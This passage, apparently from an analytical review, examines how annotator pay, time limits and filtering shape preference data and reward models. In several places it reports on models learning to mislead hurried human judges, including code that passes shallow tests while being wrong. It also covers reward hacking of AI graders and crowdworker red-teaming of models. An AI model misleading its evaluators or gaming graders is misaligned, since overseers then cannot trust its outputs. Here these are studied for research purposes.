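Treating speed as suspicious is especially awkward for a vendor that also shortens target times, because an honest worker may lose the project for being slow and then attract suspicion when she speeds up.

Judging workers on many tasks should be fairer than judging single answers. With the detector above, someone who never used AI would average two flags per 100 answers, while someone who used it for 20 of them would average nearly 18. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers this way because a small number of them account for most of the AI use, and *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use leaves patterns across a person's answers. But a worker whose natural style resembles a chatbot's would be falsely flagged on task after task, so she would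 need a person to review her case.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to labels, which have no text to examine. The buyer has AI models label the same tasks, then checks whether a worker's answers match other workers' answers more than the AI labels can explain. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. But a low score does not prove cheating, because a careful worker who happened to agree with the AI models on everything would also score badly.

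The instructions Cox obtained also tell reviewers not to explain why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. This is reasonable as a security measure, but a worker who doesn't know the evidence can't contest it. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, often on evidence that nobody could verify.

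### Checking who is working

Researchers have measured shared accounts and overstated hours much less than AI use. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. One person may have been running several accounts, but different people sharing a network would produce the same pattern.

Mercor required Katya to pass a background check and a camera interview. These make it harder to join under a false identity, but they don't establish who is doing the work a month later. Repeating the check during paid work would help, though it would take time and reduce privacy.

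Scale reportedly responded more crudely at Google. Landymore describes guidelines to refuse or remove contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That punishes honest workers for where they live and raises the price a cheat can charge for renting out an account from a permitted country.

### More time, and permission to use AI

Raising the cap in the first example from two hours to three would raise the honest worker's pay from $20 to $30 an hour. She would then gain nothing from using a chatbot unless she also lied about her time. The vendor would pay $30 more per task, and more if workers filled the extra hour. The case for raising the cap rests on incentives and on accounts like the retail expert's. Xu and Malkin found no more AI use in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one, but they scaled the pay to the survey's length, so their result is weak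 evidence about a target time that is too short for the work.

A policy of permitting AI use depends on workers admitting it, and many won't. Of the 31 people whom Veselovsky and colleagues identified as AI users by the most reliable signs, only 11 admitted it. On Prolific, all of Xu and Malkin's participants denied using AI, although the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Workers will probably be even less candid with a vendor that dismisses people for using AI.

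It could make honesty about AI use safer by listing the uses it allows, such as translation or fact-checking, and paying the same when workers disclose them. For preference labels, it could also record the worker's own choice before letting her consult a chatbot, so the developer has both her first judgment and the revised one.

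## How pay narrows who answers and what they write

Workers can label carefully and honestly and still produce data that lacks variety. The workers may be alike, or workers who differ may give the same judgments or write the same few kinds of prompt. Pay can cause each of these problems separately. For example, a developer that hired in fifty countries would still get uniform judgments if it paid people to agree.

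### Who stays on a project

The rate affects who applies. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) describes small online jobs in which workers sorted user feedback into categories. One sequence of jobs attracted 504 people and cost $424.68, or 84 cents a person. A third of the 555 people who passed the checks across all the jobs were in Venezuela. This may be because such small payments are worth more where wages are low, though the platform may already have had many Venezuelan members.

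Where annotators come from also depends on the type of work. India supplied about 20% of the annotators for the coding tasks in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but under 3% for the general ones.

Better pay doesn't guarantee a balanced group of annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected Community Alignment, a public set of preference labels from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. It had target numbers for each demographic group but still missed them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help over live video calls.

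When a worker needs more time for a task, the vendor pays for it under an hourly rate, but under a piece rate the worker's hourly earnings fall. A speed threshold could exclude slower workers altogether, even if their judgment is just as good. People who read in a second language or use a screen reader face this problem.

Unpredictable hours probably also affect who stays. When tasks arrive at half an hour's notice and run out the same evening, someone with a fixed job or a sick parent to care for will miss most of them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 86% of the data workers they surveyed worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 25% relied on public assistance. The people who put up with unpaid waiting may be those who can't turn down work, but a survey of current workers can't show who left.

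Lazear's and Herbst's results on selection suggest that performance pay would also keep the fastest workers. The people who remain may still hold different views. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in chatbot answers. A list of nationalities is therefore a poor measure of the range of opinion in a dataset, and the number of people who did the labelling may matter more.

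### Most of the labels from a few people

The number of labels a worker produces is their speed multiplied by their hours. Suppose 10 people each work 30 hours a week and produce six labels an hour, while 90 people each work three hours a week and produce four an hour. The 10 produce 1,800 labels a week and the 90 produce 1,080, so a tenth of the workforce supplies 62.5% of the data.

Early alignment datasets were more lopsided than that. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the company began evaluating crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful answers, which Anthropic collected from 324 workers. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts, around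 620 each, while the others averaged 28. A 2023 review, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reports that five people gave half of the feedback in a 2021 OpenAI project.

The work in Community Alignment, collected in two waves in 2025, was spread far more evenly among annotators. Its 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons, with a mean of 65 each and a median of 67. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations of two to four turns, and so made at most 996 comparisons, or 0.43% of the total.

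One way to compare these datasets is to ask how likely it is that two labels drawn at random came from the same person:

| Dataset | Main form of pay | Largest known shares | Chance that one person made both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic preference data, 2022 | Per task | About 20 people gave 80% | At least 3.2% |
| Anthropic safety data, 2022 | Per set of five conversations | About 50 people gave 80% | At least 1.3% |
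| Community Alignment, 2025 | Hourly | Nobody gave more than 0.43% | At most 0.43% |

The hourly wage does not explain the whole difference, because the companies also recruited differently. Meta recruited thousands of people to get a broad sample, while Anthropic wanted good conversations and kept returning to the people who wrote them.

Anthropic had about 30 "select" workers who got regular high-priority tasks. Roughly half worked through Mechanical Turk for pay per task, and the rest worked through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for an hourly wage. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a week, so each averaged four to nearly six times as many as an hourly worker. Anthropic said that the Mechanical Turk workers opted into more work and that their pay encouraged quicker conversations. But people chose their own platform, so some of the gap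 may come from differences between the people on each one.

The select group was also younger. None of the 28 who answered a demographic survey was over 54, compared with 18 of the 115 respondents in the wider pool. Pay is only one possible reason for the age difference, because Anthropic chose people partly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and half came from another platform.

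Some annotators also do far more of the labelling than others outside alignment work. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project that labelled Icelandic blog comments, 170 people averaged 114 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. Fewer people reached the later tasks, so a smaller group determined those labels.

A developer may have good reasons to rely on a few people. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at provoking harmful answers. Anthropic discouraged repetition, so it thought people who had done the task many times might have had more unusual conversations. When Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their data to account for the most prolific workers, their main comparisons between models barely changed. This supports their findings about which models were harder to attack, but it doesn't make up for missing any attacks that the other 270 people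 might have thought of.

It is hard to know how typical any of these figures are. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Vendors' contracts often restrict the release of this data.

### Paying for the majority answer

Agreement-based pay can make a varied group of workers give uniform answers, because it rewards them for hiding minority views, as in the harmful-answer example. Suppose a worker is among the 30% who prefer the blunter of two answers, and the vendor pays her $1 if her choice matches that of a random colleague. If everyone else answers honestly, she earns an average of 30 cents a task by answering honestly and 70 cents by siding with the majority.

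The penalty grows as others give in:

| Minority workers who switch | Minority share in the data | Average pay for an honest minority answer | Average pay for the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| Half | 15% | $0.15 | $0.85 |
| All | 0% | $0 | $1.00 |

In the last row, the developer sees unanimous labels on a question that divides people 70 to 30. This can happen even when every worker reads carefully. Workers do need some idea of what the majority thinks, which they may not have on a new kind of task, but they would learn it over time from reviewers' comments and rejected work.

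Pay that depends on agreement can also remove workers who don't switch their answers. If careful workers match each other 90% of the time on four-fifths of tasks, and opinion splits 70 to 30 on the rest, a worker who always holds the majority view will match a random colleague on 86% of all tasks, and one who always holds the minority view will match on 78%. A vendor that requires 80% agreement will eventually drop the second worker, although she is just as careful, and its agreement figures will then improve.

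Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%), and contrast this with 63% at Anthropic. The two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's figure measures how often crowdworkers agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic didn't use it to filter workers.

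Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics more often tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between the model's replies in better conversations. If the company had paid for agreement, workers could have earned more by sticking to easy subjects, and the pay would then have narrowed the prompts they wrote as well as their judgments.

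For Community Alignment, Meta instead told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or others might value. To catch inattention during annotator training, it used tasks in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, and removed people who failed two or more. People with unusual tastes can easily pass this check.

### When everyone should give the same answer

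Graders should agree on some labels. If a company has decided that its model must refuse a certain request, two people who make that request should both get a refusal. A grader who lets it through because she finds the policy too strict has made an error. She wasn't asked for her opinion of the policy, so paying her to match a well-chosen stored answer doesn't suppress anything the label was meant to record.

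James notes that high agreement can indicate clear guidelines and reproducible results, while low agreement may point to vague instructions or poor training. He adds that disagreement is more than noise, because some tasks are subjective and people's differing views can be worth modelling.

Developers need varied judgments when they write a rule and consistent ones when they apply it, and a single pay scheme can't easily serve both purposes. Developers could ask each worker whether an answer breaks the rule and whether she thinks it is a good answer, and pay for agreement only on the first question. She could then object to a bad rule without losing money. Workers would still need to write varied prompts, because even a rule that everyone applies identically has to be tested on a wide range of them.

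### More ideas or more original ones

A piece rate pays prompt writers for each new idea, whether or not it resembles their last one. This could encourage repetition, but experiments on creative work have had more mixed results.

Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson (2008), in *Measuring and Motivating Quantity, Creativity, or Both*, asked people to invent rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for a phrase. Paying for quantity increased the number of puzzles, while paying for creativity ratings produced fewer puzzles with higher average ratings. Rewarding both worked no better than rewarding quantity alone, even on a score that combined the two.

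Whether the lower average matters depends on what the buyer can discard. Forty ideas contain two original ones if 5% are original, as do twenty if 10% are. A safety team can discard the repeats, but it has to sort through the ideas to find them. If it trains on everything, the repeats outnumber the original ideas.

Paying for quantity may also make later work more creative. In *Incentivizing the Creative Process* (2019), Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson found that people paid by the idea initially produced more ideas than people paid a flat fee, but not more creative ones. When both groups returned about ten days later, those who had been paid by the idea did more creative work. A contractor whose project closes after two days has no such second session. The study's task was also harmless fun, making rebus puzzles, whereas a worker who has spent a week writing prompts about abuse may not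 come back with fresh ideas.

### Paying for attacks on a model

For its 2022 safety data, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the attempt, at $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which would earn them $15 to $19. Someone who finished a set every ten minutes would have made $45 to $57 an hour.

Some workers wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence and submitted it repeatedly with different words in the gaps. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to workers trying to earn more by finishing tasks faster. The explanation is plausible, but only the 17 workers from Upwork, out of 324, were paid by the hour, which is a small group for comparison. The templates appeared even though the interface asked workers to describe their plan before each attempt and to keep to one topic, and a set typically covered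 five different topics.

Other gaps in the data probably had little to do with pay. Anthropic staff found kinds of attack that the workers had not tried, and nobody had asked the models for harmful code. Ganguli and colleagues thought more domain experts might have filled such gaps, though they had also kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

The Outlier project paid nothing for failed attempts. Paying only for success removes the reward for hopeless attempts, but it strengthens the reward for repeating whatever works. Suppose a success pays $10. A familiar approach takes ten minutes and works 60% of the time, while a new idea takes half an hour and works 15% of the time. The familiar approach earns an average of $36 an hour and the new idea earns $3. A success with the new idea would have to pay $120 to match the familiar approach.

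Workers would also favour the kinds of harm that are easiest to provoke. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests involving nonviolent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, succeeded more often than the other common types.

People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attempts, they and the original worker reached a kappa of only 0.49 on that yes-or-no judgment. A worker whose pay depended on it would have good reason to choose blatant attacks over subtle ones.

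Prizes can reward novelty more directly. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a public contest for finding previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models, and judged entries partly on novelty. But if 500 teams each spent 40 hours on such a contest, they would average $25 an hour, and most would get nothing. Contests therefore favour people who can afford to work for free, which narrows the group again. Contestants also have reason to keep promising ideas to themselves until the deadline.

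A vendor could instead add a bonus for variety to ordinary pay. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a set of exam questions for testing models in 91 languages, paid one to contributors of new material who chose money over co-authorship. They earned 50 to 70 cents a question, with higher rates for larger contributions, plus 5% of the total if their questions covered one or two subjects, or 10% if they covered more.

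For someone who submitted 2,000 questions at 70 cents each, covering a third subject raised the payment from $1,470 to $1,540. The extra $70 is worthwhile if they already have exam papers for that subject, but probably not if finding them takes a day. A fourth subject added nothing. Beyond 2,000 questions, the rate fell to 5 cents each, so no contributor had much reason to keep going and dominate the collection.

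It is easier to count the subjects that attacks cover than to judge whether an attack is new. A vendor that paid extra for new attacks would have to compare each submission with thousands of earlier ones, and a worker could try to disguise an old idea by rewording it. A bonus for each new type of harm would be easier to check, but workers might then submit one weak example of every type.

### Uniform answers that pay doesn't explain

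Chatbots often give similar answers to the same question. Two lines of research from 2025 offer explanations that don't depend on how much annotators were paid.

Annotators have little variety to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that the answers nearly always leaned towards secular and individualist values. In English, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer reflecting traditional values. An annotator who wants such an answer can't select it from the other sets, however well she is paid.

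To find out how much this matters, the researchers took people out of the experiment. An AI judge with a fixed preference, such as one for traditional values, labelled every set of answers, and they trained models on its choices. They then measured how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. For a small Llama model trained towards traditional values with a common method, direct preference optimisation, the results were:

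| How the candidate answers were made | Judge prefers the trained model |
|---|---|
| One model, each answer written independently | 49% |
| 21 models, each answer written independently | 56% |
| One model, told to write four answers with diverse values | 81% |

Here 50% means training achieved nothing. The labels were about as consistent as possible, and no worker had been paid or hurried, yet training mostly failed until the candidate answers differed. Community Alignment used the third method for this reason. The experiment covered only two broad dimensions of values, so the method may help less with other kinds of disagreement.

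The other explanation is that people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological research showing that people tend to favour what they have met before and can read easily. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated as equally correct from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference. They measured familiarity by the probability that a language model with no preference training gave to each answer. Annotators tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful.

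Their model of the score an annotator gives is

score = true quality + *α* × log(familiarity),

where *α* is above zero if people favour familiar text. In theory, training on such scores raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β*, where *β* measures how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Take two equally good jokes that the model would originally have told 60% and 40% of the time. With *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.125, the power is 5, and the trained model tells the first joke 88% of the time.

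A well-paid annotator with plenty of time could also be biased toward familiar answers. Hurrying might make the bias worse, since familiar text is quicker to read and easier to approve, but the HelpSteer comparison didn't vary pay or time. A vendor could test this by randomly splitting annotators into two groups, giving both the same pairs of answers but setting a tight target time for one group and a generous one for the other, and comparing how often each group picked the more familiar answer.

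## How faults in labels reach the trained model

Guessing mostly makes each label less informative, but if many annotators always pick the longer answer, the model can learn to write longer answers. The two kinds of annotator may still get the same number of labels wrong.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

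P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The reward model gives answers A and B to the same prompt the scores r_A and r_B. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then P = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard method before proposing its own. In the standard method, each label carries a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer. If the model already scores one answer three points higher, the penalty is 0.05 for a label that agrees and 3.05 for one that disagrees. A careless mistake on an obvious pair therefore changes the scores much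 more than a correct label does.

### Random errors

Suppose annotators flip a share ε of their labels at random. The probability that A wins the label becomes

(1 − 2ε)σ(r_A − r_B) + ε.

If a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are flipped, an answer that careful people prefer 90% of the time gets only 74% of the labels. It still ranks first, as it would for any ε below one half, but a developer who fits the ordinary formula to these labels would estimate its lead at 1.05 points instead of the true 2.20.

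The developer can compensate by buying more labels. For pairs that divide careful people almost evenly, the information in each label falls by a factor of (1 − 2ε)². The loss is greater for clear pairs:

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed for a near-even pair | Labels needed for a 90–10 pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 15.6 |

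An annotator who guesses on 40% of tasks gets 20% of her labels wrong, since half her guesses are right. If hurrying raised her error rate from 10% to 20%, she would need to produce 78% more labels an hour to supply the same information about near-even pairs.

The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy gains in pay experiments. The two-point gain from the bonus that Laux and colleagues tested would help as much as collecting roughly 14% more labels, and replacing their vague standard with clear rules would help as much as doubling the number of labels. Both figures assume that the errors are random and that the same changes would improve the accuracy of preference labels by as much.

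An error rate of 20% is plausible even without time pressure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their preference judgments after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone had a stable preference and flipped 20% of labels at random, their two attempts would match 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the flip rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%, and some people may have changed their minds.

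Afsharrad and colleagues measured what random errors do to a reward model. They took HelpSteer2, a set of human preference labels with seven levels from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, and replaced some labels with a random level. About three in seven of the replacements fall on the wrong side. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that keeps the strength of each preference, and tested how often it picked the better answer:

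| Labels replaced | Labels on the wrong side (approximate) | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

When half the labels were replaced, accuracy fell by only two points on RewardBench's safety questions but by more than 18 on its reasoning questions. The reasoning score rose again when 75% were replaced, so the results for single categories are probably unstable. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one level up or down at random, and the reward model did as well as before. An annotator who is careless about the difference between "better" and "much better" may do little harm, as long as she errs in both directions.

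Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tested how label errors affect a trained chatbot. They flipped labels in a safety dataset, then trained one reward model on all of them and another with a filter that drops labels contradicting those on similar answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against each reward model and had a second AI model judge its safety. The filter raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another test, FFT. Because both chatbots depended on the same bad labels, these gains measure only what the filter recovered, not the full effect of the errors.

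### Errors that point the same way

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. Annotators who are short of time supply 30% of the labels and always pick the longer answer, while the other annotators' labels split evenly. The longer answer then wins 65% of the labels, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to them would score it 0.62 points higher.

More labels don't correct this bias. The developer can estimate how often labelers choose the longer answer to within about nine percentage points with 100 labels and to within one with 10,000, but the estimate approaches 65% when it should be 50%. Taking the majority of three labels increases the error, because the longer answer then wins 72% of the time.

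Training the main model can enlarge the error again. In theory, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(*d*/*β*), where *β* is again the pull towards the model's starting point. If *β* is 0.25 and the longer answer leads by about 0.6 points, a model that originally gave the two answers equally often will give the longer one 92% of the time.

Real preference data favours length. In the clinical comparisons studied for *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. It is less clear whether hurrying strengthens this preference for length. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that annotators' response times carried little information about how strongly they preferred an answer, even among texts of similar length. It suggests that annotators may skim longer texts,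 but didn't test this.

Other inconsistencies can also shift ratings systematically. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data. This reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had shared the others' views and only made random errors, removing them should have changed the averages much less. They may also have held different views, so the remaining labels weren't necessarily more correct.

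Reward models can learn such patterns as shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced reward models' preference for length, jargon and vagueness to training data where preferred answers often had these features. Training on extra examples that penalised the features brought the reward models closer to human judgments. Miscalibration fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length, and it rose slightly for sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user).

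Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a more serious side effect when they trained a small Llama model against a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had similarly replaced another. A developer therefore can't assume that it can buy hurried labels and correct their bias afterwards.

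### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on time-limited judges. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. The judges had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. When judging answers, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

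Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

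The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, and the programming reward imitated this hurried review. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass such tests while still being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

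Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the setup. The code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement.

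They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but the original figures are now weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

An annotator who has no time to read the passage, like a reward model that never receives it, can only reward arguments that sound right. This is an analogy, because Wen and colleagues' time-limited judges evaluated finished models, and no model was trained on their labels. The study also kept pay and time limits fixed, so its results don't show whether five more minutes would have helped.

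### Tired and distressed annotators

Working conditions could push many annotators' labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and strong validation. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from safety labelling that the same people do on other days.

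Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain makes preference annotators more likely to choose the supportive answer. They propose a way to test this but have no direct evidence that it happens, and their numbers are illustrations. If strain affects a fifth of labels and makes the supportive answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, that answer's overall share rises by three points. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift.

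Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among preference annotators.

One prediction is that labelers increasingly prefer answers that validate the user as they see more disturbing material. Testing this requires vendors' records of what each labeler saw and when. Outsiders can test whether models validate users more when they are distressed, but a company might have designed its model to behave that way.

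The nearest measurement of long labelling jobs is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth or seventh batch the average was between 1.7 and 1.9, though the trend was consistent for only two of them. Longer runs may be a sign of fatigue, and agreement between the annotators also fell in the later batches. But the sample is too small and the task too different to establish how tired people compare chatbot answers.

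### One rubric, many scores

With a rubric, a developer needs fewer human judgments, because an AI grader can apply the checklist to every answer the model writes. Suppose an expert spends four hours on a rubric at $60 an hour, and the grader uses it on 16 answers in each of 20 rounds of training. The rubric costs $240, or 75 cents for each of the 320 answers, before the cost of running the grader. If the expert ran out of time and left out a check that a cited law is still in force, that check is missing from all 320 scores, whereas a careless preference label affects one comparison.

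An omission of this kind affects only one prompt unless the writer repeats it. A hurried expert who pastes "explains the reasoning in detail" into 200 rubrics could reward length in 64,000 answers. But each rubric is used to score 320 answers, so an hour's review by a second expert at $60 an hour adds only about 19 cents to the cost of each score. A developer therefore has a much stronger case for generous time limits on rubrics than on single labels.

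Carefully written rubrics can still miss differences in quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, gave 51 lawyers legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. Legal experts had written the rubrics, and other experts had reviewed them. The lawyers scored some documents with the rubrics and compared others in pairs:

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
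|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Favoured the document of higher intended quality | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Documents of different intended quality got the same score on a rubric criterion about three-quarters of the time. AI graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

The advantage of comparisons partly reflects length, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. About 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as shortness hurts it. Some of that may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more words. The study didn't train a model on either kind of judgment, so it doesn't show which is better for training.

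AI graders add errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly on mathematics and code. They found that random errors mostly slow training down, while mistakes that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after clean training. In another experiment, a grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

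Random errors aren't always harmless. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable damage when 20% to 30% of the training data was wrong, and it found no safe level of error. Gupta and Joshi think that separating the types of error resolves most conflicts between such findings. Neither work studied human preference labels, but a rubric criterion that an answer can satisfy with a stock phrase would create the kind of error a model can learn to exploit.

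Using several AI graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges erred so similarly that together they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

### Filtering and AI feedback

Developers filter their data before training on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five labels per task, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the task if those three differed by more than two levels. Like agreement-based pay, this filter screens out honest minority views along with careless labels, and it keeps any mistake that annotators share.

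Pan and colleagues' filter has a similar weakness. It assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar answers than wrong labels are, and this assumption fails if every hurried annotator uses the same shortcut.

Pan and colleagues used a program to flag possible labeling errors in several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of labels in the original HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% in a dataset based on online forums. These figures aren't error rates, because the program can't distinguish a careless label from an unusual opinion. They also don't isolate the effect of pay, because the datasets differ in much more than how annotators were paid.

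Replacing annotators with an AI model removes the incentive to hurry, since the model isn't paid. But the model has biases that collecting more labels from it won't remove. HelpSteer3-Preference notes that GPT-4, which labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4's accuracy on RewardBench was 86%, and reward models trained on good human labels did substantially better. Newer models may judge better, but a developer needs some trustworthy human labels to find out.

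### What datasets disclose about pay

HelpSteer3-Preference gives unusual detail about who made its labels. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated supplied those for other languages. The paper describes the qualifications annotators needed, the scale they used and the rules for discarding labels. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in one or two sentences.

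The paper's account of how NVIDIA built the dataset doesn't report what the annotators earned, whether the vendors paid by the task or the hour, or how long each task was supposed to take. Without that information, a researcher can't tell whether the pay affected the labels.

The labels differ by vendor. Annotators at Scale AI often called one answer clearly better, while annotators at Translated more often gave cautious judgments near the middle of the scale. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer in quality. Pay and time limits could also have contributed, but the published labels aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

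Meta disclosed more for Community Alignment, including the range of hourly rates, but a researcher couldn't detect hurried work from rates alone. They would also need target times, hours worked and an anonymous identifier for each annotator. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify annotators, but usually lack records of workload and breaks.

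Laux and colleagues and Beck and colleagues varied bonuses and measured the labels, while Afsharrad and colleagues and Pan and colleagues corrupted labels and measured the resulting models. None of them produced labels under two pay schemes and trained a model on each set, so the effect of pay on a model's behaviour has to be inferred from separate experiments.
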